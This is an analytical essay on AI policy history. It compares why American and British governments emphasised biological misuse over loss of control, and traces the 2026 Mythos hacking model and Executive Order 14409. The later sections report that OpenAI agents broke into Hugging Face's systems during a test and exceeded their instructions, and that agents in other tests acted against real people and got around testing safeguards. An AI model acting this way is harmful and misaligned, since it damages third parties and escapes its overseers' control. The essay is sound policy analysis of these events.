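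Some critics suspected a commercial motive. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their most powerful models and kept the weights private, while Meta published the weights of its Llama models. Semafor observed in November 2023 that people had repeatedly cited biological weapons as a reason for caution about open release. A rule against publishing powerful models would have hurt Meta and helped its competitors.

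Biological misuse was also a more convenient risk for the closed companies to emphasize than loss of control, because keeping a model's weights private helps prevent misuse but does not solve the problem of controlling the model. This is an inference about the companies' interests, and no company has given it as a reason.

The closed companies argue for caution on technical grounds. While a model runs on their own computers, they can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but they lose that control once they publish the weights. In July 2026, OpenAI said its tests indicated that leading Chinese models, which are free to download, lacked the same kinds of protection, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

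Safeguards also have drawbacks for the companies that use them. Researchers complained that the biological restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and the company loosened them in August 2026.

None of this settles the companies' motives, but a warning can benefit the company that gives it and still be correct. The 2023 policies did not favour the closed companies much. The voluntary commitments left Meta free to publish its weights, and the order's reporting rule covered large models whether or not developers released them openly. Amodei and Altman proposed tests that their own companies would have had to pass. Strict rules can help established companies by keeping out smaller competitors, but Amodei had accepted that such rules might slow the whole industry.

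### The British comparison

Britain had been through the same pandemic as the United States, and its AI Taskforce worked with RAND and Gryphon. Yet its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit spent about three times as many words on loss of control as on biological and chemical weapons combined. If the pandemic, the chatbot tests or contact with these organisations always led governments to put biology first, the British papers should have been closer to the American order.

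One difference was that Bengio and Christiano, two specialists in loss of control, advised on the discussion paper. A network can therefore make either danger more prominent, depending on who is in it.

The type of document also mattered. A discussion paper can explore a speculative danger at length without asking anyone to act on it. An executive order tells a named agency to carry out a task, often by a deadline, so its drafters need to know what they want done. They had many possible tasks for biology but few for loss of control. The British government also favoured biology when it later announced large programmes, with far more backing for the AI Biosecurity Lab than for the Alignment Project.

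Several things differed between the two countries at once, so comparing them cannot show whether Britain's advisers or its choice of document had the greater effect. But the comparison weakens any explanation in which a single cause, present in both countries, automatically put biology ahead.

### A demonstration of hacking in 2026

Events in the spring of 2026 provided a better test of whether demonstrations change policy. In February, Trump had said that his administration would not do business with Anthropic again. On 7 April, the company announced Mythos, a model that it said could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and limited access to selected customers. Ten days later, the White House chief of staff was planning to meet Amodei, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026).

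David Sacks, a prominent critic who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, asked whether the warning was part of Anthropic's "Chicken Little routine", but decided that on cyber security it was "more on the real side". Some industry experts still suspected a marketing ploy, but the British AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found it a step up from earlier ones.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order set up a classified process for deciding which models to cover, based on their cyber capabilities. The government would ask developers of those models for up to 30 days to examine them before wider release. The Research Service lists nine tasks for federal agencies, and none is specifically about biological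 weapons or loss of control.

The order fits the second explanation well. The government's cyber agencies had existed throughout 2025, when Trump's team was concentrating on removing barriers to AI. The Washington Post reported, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that this focus began to change when a new generation of models proved able to hack into computer networks. The funded network is a less likely cause, since Trump had revoked the order its members helped write and was openly hostile to Anthropic.

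As in 2023, existing institutions influenced what the order contained, even though a demonstration seems to help explain when the government acted. Most of the order's tasks went to bodies that already worked on cyber security, such as the National Security Agency.

Hacking is also easier to demonstrate than biological misuse. When a model finds a flaw in a program, an engineer can confirm the flaw and fix it. Proving that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus might require making one. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) quotes an AI safety expert who, in September 2026, was still warning of a future "'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio". The difficulty of demonstrating biological misuse may be why the June order left biology out, even though AI models had been outscoring virologists on a written test for more than a year.

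### Did the 2026 incidents raise the profile of loss of control?

If officials respond to demonstrations, official texts should have given loss of control more prominence in the second half of 2026. That July, OpenAI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber security test. In an open letter to Congress on 29 July, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) blamed decisions that OpenAI had made in developing and testing the system. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in its own tests had acted against real people.

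Some governments did change their emphasis. The leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September cited recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards, so here the link between the incidents and the text is on record. The Paris declaration in November also named loss of control, but still after misuse.

The American evidence is less clear. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, before the July incident, so its omission of loss of control is not evidence of how officials reacted. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June said that AI used for national security should be "steerable, and controllable", but it also predated the incident and concerned the government's own use of AI. The Research Service thought that the executive order continued a shift from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to security against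 threats such as cyber attacks.

In August, the month after the agents broke into Hugging Face, the Washington Post reported on a recent series of briefings about biological risk between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. The newspaper also cited a Politico report that the White House was starting a new initiative with its cyber security office and a senior health official. Officials were evidently still interested in biology, although the briefings may have been planned before the break-in.

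An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers is both a cyber security problem and a failure of control. Officials can respond by strengthening networks and testing models for hacking ability, which the June order already covered, without asking why the agent exceeded its instructions. The incidents could therefore lead to more cyber security work while leaving loss of control without an office or budget of its own. The September statement went further, but the measures it backed were still proposals.
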